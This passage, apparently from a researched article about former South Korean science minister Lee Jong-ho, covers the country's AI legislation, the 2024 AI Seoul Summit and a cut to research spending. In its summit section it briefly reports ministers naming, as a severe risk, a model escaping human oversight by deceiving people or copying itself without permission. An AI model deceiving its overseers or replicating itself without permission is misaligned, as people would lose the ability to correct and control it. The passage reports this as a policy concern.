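Industry criticized the same bill as too strict about high-risk AI, which is hard to reconcile with Oh's description. According to Shin & Kim, the December 2022 version would have required companies to give advance notice that a system was high-risk AI and to take steps to make it reliable. The most likely explanation is that the merged bill imposed duties but had no means of enforcing them. The public could not check this because the merged text was still not public when Park and colleagues finished their article in April 2024.

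Lee had told companies in Pangyo that he would "innovate regulations" and look into reliability and ethics, and the bill combined similar aims. On 16 April 2024, a legal subcommittee of the new strategy council reviewed the EU's AI Act, and the ministry used the occasion to urge lawmakers to pass the pending bill, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations*. Kang Do-hyun, who followed Park Yoon-kyu as vice minister, said that July that the law would support innovation and not impose restrictions, as Yoo (2024) reported in *South Korea's vice ICT minister talks AI with MLex*. This may have reassured companies, but Jinbonet and the commission had complained about the lack of restrictions.

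The AI bill lapsed when the assembly's term ended on 29 May 2024. The parties held their last full session the day before, but major committees did not meet to send bills to it, so the AI bill never came to a vote. Asia Economy's *Farewell 21st National Assembly... K-Chips and AI Bills Also Disappear* reports that a much less disputed bill on industrial secrets failed in the same way. The end of the term only partly explains the AI bill's failure, since lawmakers had had more than 15 months to move it forward. *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that concern about generative AI and deepfakes had held the bill up.

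Companies also complained about the bill's failure. One person in the industry, quoted in Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail*, said companies would be fighting for survival if later rules forced services to close. That is a fair worry, but "allow first, regulate later" would have carried the same risk.

### The AI Basic Act

The next assembly merged 19 bills and passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, the same day as the Digital Inclusion Act. Only one of the seven lawmakers behind the earlier proposals was still a member, but much of the structure survived, as the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows.

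| | 2023 AI bill | AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | AI plan every three years; AI committee | AI plan every three years; AI committee chaired by the president |
| Systems with special duties | High-risk AI | High-impact AI and generative AI |
| Main duties | Advance notice and steps to ensure reliability | Transparency, safety and operators' responsibilities |
| Enforcement | No penalties, according to APC | Investigations by the ministry, and fines for some breaches |

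"High-impact" is the new name for high-risk AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The more important change is the addition of generative AI. The earlier proposals sorted systems by use, such as hiring or lending, and a general chatbot has no single use. By late 2024 lawmakers also knew of a scandal in which Korean Telegram users had made sexual images with AI, mostly of underage girls, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. A law passed in early 2023 would probably have needed amending almost at once, so the delay had some benefit. But it also left companies with only voluntary guidance on AI until January 2026, apart from general laws such as the privacy law.

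The second debate was mostly about who should enforce the law and how far it should reach. The culture ministry raised the question of making companies store or disclose their training data, but IAPP reports that the final text left this out. On 21 November 2024 the science ministry added Article 40, which lets the minister investigate AI companies, and a subcommittee dealt with the clause in a single day, according to Asia Economy's *'Investigation Authority to Minister of Science and ICT' Clause Processed*. The law had been discussed for four years, but this clause, one of its strongest powers, was added hurriedly.

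Lee's successor, Yoo Sang-im, promised three days before the final vote to apply the Act with as little regulation as possible, according to Asia Economy's *Minister Yusangim of MSIT*. The ministry published its draft of the detailed rules in September 2025. IAPP's opinion article *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argued that the draft put industry first to such an extent that the law's regulatory side became "largely symbolic". When lawmakers proposed suspending some of the duties on companies, the human rights commission asked parliament to be cautious, according to MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025). The commission had earlier criticised the 2023 bill, which the Act replaced, as too weak.

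The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. An amendment passed three weeks earlier mostly gave a legal basis to initiatives the government had already announced, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025). The amendment also requires officials to consult people who have trouble using AI. In May 2026 the ministry proposed that this group include jobseekers, farmers, women returning to work and employees of small firms outside the capital region, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

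Lawmakers have since proposed both loosening and extending the AI Basic Act. A bill filed on 8 July 2026 would exempt editing tools and cultural products from the labelling rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act including provisions on AI labelling exemptions*. Another, filed on 20 July, would add human rights protections and a ban on discrimination in the development and use of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act to establish human rights protections*.

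## The AI Seoul Summit and the end of Lee's term

On 1 November 2023, Lee spoke at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. He said that countries must secure the safety and reliability of AI "within the scope that does not hinder the development of AI technology", according to The Korea Times' *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit* (2023). He also presented the Digital Bill of Rights, which his ministry had published five weeks earlier, and called for an international AI organisation under the United Nations.

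South Korea became co-host of the next meeting. The original plan was a "mini" summit, held online six months later, to review what governments had done since Bletchley. It grew into a two-day event, with ministers meeting in person in Seoul. France was to host the next full summit.

### Preparing for Seoul

The South Korean and British governments co-chaired both days. Yoon and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, would lead an online session for heads of government on 21 May 2024. Lee and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, would lead the ministers' meeting the next day, according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*. The hosts kept the Bletchley invitation list but invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS.

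On the Korean side, the science ministry was responsible for the ministers' session. The foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, spoke for the government about the leaders' texts. He and Lee attended a forum for AI companies on the second day.

The Bletchley summit had dealt mainly with safety. For Seoul, the hosts added innovation and inclusivity, which meant sharing the opportunities of AI fairly, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The wider agenda suited South Korea, which was trying to build an AI industry as well as regulate one, and it matched the condition Lee had put on safety at Bletchley. It probably also left less time to discuss AI's dangers than there had been at Bletchley.

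### Four voluntary texts

| Text | Who agreed to it | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the European Union | Cooperation on AI safety, innovation and inclusivity; an annex on safety research |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | 16 organisations that develop AI | Managing severe risks from the most advanced models |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and the European Union | Defining severe risks, widening access to AI, limiting its use of energy |
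| Seoul AI Business Pledge, 22 May | 14 companies, six of them Korean | Responsible development and shared benefits |

None of the four is legally binding. The leaders' declaration is the most general. In its more practical annex, the leaders said they intended to build a network of AI safety institutes, which might share information about models and create tests together. The declaration does not include Lee's idea of a UN organisation, though the leaders welcomed several UN initiatives and looked forward to a report from the UN's advisory body on AI.

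The ministers were more specific about danger, describing two kinds of severe risk in the text reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A model might help a terrorist group or other non-state actor make chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out with companies and researchers when such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the summit in France.

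The strongest promise in the four texts is in the companies' safety commitments, where they agree to stop developing a model if they cannot control its risks. But each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable, so one that sets its limit high enough can keep the promise without changing much.

In the business pledge, the companies agreed to use watermarks and similar methods to identify content made with AI, share good safety practice, create jobs and help vulnerable people. Lee called the pledge "a voluntary commitment", according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*.

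China had signed the Bletchley declaration but is not among the countries listed in the Ministerial Statement. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reports that Chinese representatives signed both the ministerial and the business texts, but this seems to be a mistake, since the business pledge lists no Chinese company either. The governments that agreed on the severe risks therefore did not include one of the two countries most likely to build the models that pose them.

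### Low-power chips in the ministers' text

One passage of the Ministerial Statement is close to Lee's own programme. The ministers encouraged companies to develop and use more efficient AI models and "inputs such as applying low-power AI chips", and to run environmentally friendly data centres. Less than four weeks earlier, the Korean government had adopted its AI-Semiconductor Initiative, with the goal of leading the world in low-power AI chips. The Asia Business Daily headlined its report *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada treated the passage as South Korea's contribution.

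It was a diplomatic success for Lee, but its commercial value was small. No government promised to buy energy-efficient chips, and data centre operators who want to save electricity can choose an efficient American chip as easily as one from FuriosaAI.

### Supporters and critics

Lee hoped the results would carry over to France and produce a "Seoul Effect". Ramage (2024), who supported the summit, called the companies' safety commitments a "landmark" in *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* and thought a common framework between governments might be taking shape. Ramage works for the Korea Economic Institute of America, a registered agent of a Korean public research body, so the praise comes from a source friendly to South Korea.

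The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada credited South Korea with broadening the debate and welcomed the network of safety institutes. It also pointed out that the promises were voluntary and had no clear targets or criteria for judging whether AI was safe.

Others wanted governments to go further. Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said that the people affected should set the rules through their governments. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, wanted companies to prove that a product met mandatory safety standards before they sold it. The AI bill that Lee's ministry was supporting at the time had the opposite rule, "allow first, regulate later".

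Lee partly agreed with them. In a Reuters interview carried by Fox News (2024), he said that laws tended to lag behind technology but that the public needed "flexible laws and regulations" to use AI safely. The AI bill lapsed a week later, leaving South Korea without an AI law. The country had just led 26 others in recognising that governments should establish frameworks for the risks of frontier AI.

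The voluntary approach is still defensible, because governments could not have negotiated a treaty in the six months after Bletchley, and in 2024 they had few reliable tests on which to base binding limits. This defence depends on governments then building the capacity to test, which South Korea had itself promised to do.

### The AI safety institute

A safety institute is a public body that studies the risks of advanced AI and develops ways to test for them. At the summit, Yoon argued for connecting these institutes across countries, and South Korea pledged to found one by the end of 2024. Lee said his ministry would strengthen cooperation with such institutes, and he expected them to be a larger part of the next summit.

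The Korean institute opened in November 2024, on schedule but three months after Lee had left. The AI Basic Act, passed the following month, gave it a legal basis and the task of analysing safety risks and working on cooperation. Some other parts of the Act have made less progress. According to the Stimson Center, the ministry had still not set up the AI Policy Center, which the Act also provides for, by July 2026.

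The institute is the most lasting result of the ministry's work on safety under Lee. The duties the Act imposes alongside it are fairly light. Its safety requirements apply only to "high-performance" systems, which officials identify by a very high threshold of computing power, and the ministry decided not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Stimson Center also criticises the rules for concentrating on assessments and reports while giving little attention to whether the resulting systems are safe. Direct testing of models would partly answer that criticism.

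### The cut to research spending

While promoting Korean AI policy abroad, Lee was defending a large cut in research spending at home. On 22 August 2023 he announced that the main research budget, the part that the science ministry divides among the government's research programmes, would be 21.5 trillion won in 2024, about 3.4 trillion less than in 2023. Funding would fall by 10.8 per cent for state research institutes and 6.2 per cent for basic research. Officials would also rank projects against one another and restructure the bottom fifth every year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Next Year's National R&D Budget Cut by 3.4 Trillion Won* (2023).

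In December the National Assembly restored 621.7 billion won, which brought total government research spending for 2024 to 26.5 trillion. Officials first put the 2023 total at about 31 trillion won, which makes the cut 14.7 per cent. They later adjusted it to 29.3 trillion, as Daum's *Seoul to expand science R&D budget* (2024) explains, and that makes the cut a little over 9 per cent.

The order came from Yoon, who on 28 June 2023 attacked research projects that shared out money through collusion, used the word "cartel", and told officials to review the budget from scratch. *Concerns grow over gov't plan to cut R&D budget* (Park, 2023) cites people familiar with the plan who said a shortage of tax revenue was another motive.

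The ministry had prepared a budget of 25.4 trillion won, slightly more than the year before, and planned to move money from weaker projects to better ones. The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Paek Kyunghoon* describes how the budget was then cut, citing an October 2025 interim report by a ministry task force. Choi Sang-mok, Yoon's senior secretary for economic affairs, told the ministry to start from 10 trillion won and then led the work of adding items back one at a time. On 20 July, at a meeting chaired by Yoon, the president's office set the figure at 17.4 trillion. The ministry argued for more and got 21.5 trillion.

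According to this account, Lee's ministry recovered about 4 trillion won. The ministry was investigating itself and had an obvious interest in blaming the president's office. But according to The Asia Business Daily's *No Jongmyeon Unveils the Truth Behind R&D Budget Cuts* (2025), the ministry's internal documents from July 2023 also record Choi's request for 10 trillion won, made the day after he reported to Yoon.

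### How Lee defended it

Lee publicly sided with the president from the beginning. On 10 July 2023, while the ministry was working from Choi's 10 trillion won, he told reporters that Yoon's criticism was part of "a process for conducting proper R&D", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho*. In August he promised that "interest cartels" would never take root again and said he felt responsible for not dealing with inefficiency earlier.

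By December Lee was denying that he, Yoon or the ministry had ever called the country's researchers a cartel, and that the restructuring had any connection with a cartel, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT's Budget for Next Year Decreases by 1.6%*. The first denial may be true in a narrow sense, since he and Yoon had not applied the word to researchers in general. The second is very hard to believe, because the plan the ministry drew up for Yoon in mid-2023 had "Break Up the R&D Cartel" in its title.

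Lee's better argument was that research money should be concentrated. He compared it to sunlight passing through a magnifying glass, which burns a hole in paper only if someone keeps it focused. South Korea did have many small projects, and a national audit that began on the day of Yoon's speech gave Lee's view some support. The auditors found that research had produced too little for its cost because targets were low and evaluations were a formality. They advised improving efficiency, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Audit Board's Two-Year Probe Following Yoon's 'R&D Cartel' Criticism Ends with Only*.

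But the cut was not very focused. In October 2026 the ministry released a survey of 33,156 projects that had been due to continue in 2024. *윤석열의 'R&D 예산 삭감' 폭거, 재발 방지 대책이 없다?* (정, 2026) reports that about 70 per cent of them had their funding cut, by a third on average. Among the science ministry's own continuing projects, the share was almost 94 per cent, or 11,642 out of 12,421. If the ministry had been picking out weak research, it would have left far more projects alone.

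### Researchers, AI and chips

Researchers were angry, and some began to leave. The Korea Times (2023) reported that an employee of a state chemistry institute wrote on Blind, an anonymous app for verified employees, about accepting a job in Europe because of the cut. Eleven unions and associations from the left and the right formed a coalition to recover the money, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Internal Crackdown and Division Encouraged Within Research Institutes*. Nobel laureates visiting Seoul also criticized the cut. The Korean physicists Kim Bongjae and Go Ara warned in *Nature* that young scientists would have fewer chances to start their own projects, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Domestic Scientists Contribute to Nature*.

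Opposition lawmakers questioned Lee at a parliamentary audit in October 2023. Ko Min-jung pointed out that the government was cutting money for digital learning centres and for making kiosks easier to use, a month after Yoon had promised the UN to work to close the digital divide. Lee replied that the ministry could carry out its plans with a streamlined budget, according to The Asia Business Daily's *R&D Budget Dispute* (2023). Ruling party members argued that spending had grown too fast under the previous president and that much of it was waste.

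AI and semiconductors did better than most fields, but AI research at the state institutes lost funding. The government gave AI 777.2 billion won and semiconductors 636.2 billion across the main research budget for 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Strategic Technology Budget Increased by 3.4 Trillion Won* (2024). Both were "national strategic technologies", a group whose funding Lee had proposed to raise by 6.3 per cent. Yet figures from the institutes showed their AI research funding falling by 28.4 per cent, to 68.4 billion won, as The Korea Times' *Foreign media question Korea's capability in AI after R&D budget cuts* (2023) reports.

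In December Lee said he regretted not communicating enough with scientists. On 27 June 2024 his ministry raised the main research budget for 2025 to 24.8 trillion won, a record, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Next Year's Major R&D Budget Hits Record High of 24.8 Trillion Won* (2024). Total research spending reached 29.6 trillion won in 2025, and the government proposed 35.3 trillion for 2026, according to the University of Seoul (2025). The 2025 total was higher than the adjusted figure for 2023 but lower than the original one.

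Some of the grants took longer to return. 정 reports that small grants for basic research disappeared in 2024 and 2025, and that the ministry did not begin paying them again until September 2026.

### Lee's replacement

In July 2024 Yoon nominated Yoo Sang-im, a materials scientist at Seoul National University, to succeed Lee. Yoo took over on 16 August. Lee is now a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the same university.

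There is no good evidence that the budget cut led to Lee's departure. He stayed in office for almost a year after he announced the cut, and the government had decided to reverse most of it before naming his successor. He had also carried out and defended what the president wanted.

Lee's exact role in the cut is still unsettled. At the parliamentary audit in October 2025, Bae Kyung-hoon, the next government's science minister, confirmed that the president's office had led the process and apologised to those affected. The office of No Jongmyeon, the lawmaker who had obtained the documents, said that the ministry's own investigation was limited in how far it could go, and planned to call Choi as a witness. In August 2026 the task force had still not published its final report, according to 정.

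The new government has made non-binding promises not to cut continuing projects and to aim for research spending of 5 per cent of the national budget. The research budget for 2027 is 39.5 trillion won, about 4.8 per cent, and the bill to write the 5 per cent goal into law was still in committee in November 2026, according to *R&D 예산 삭감 '후폭풍'…방지대책 어디까지* (정, 2026).
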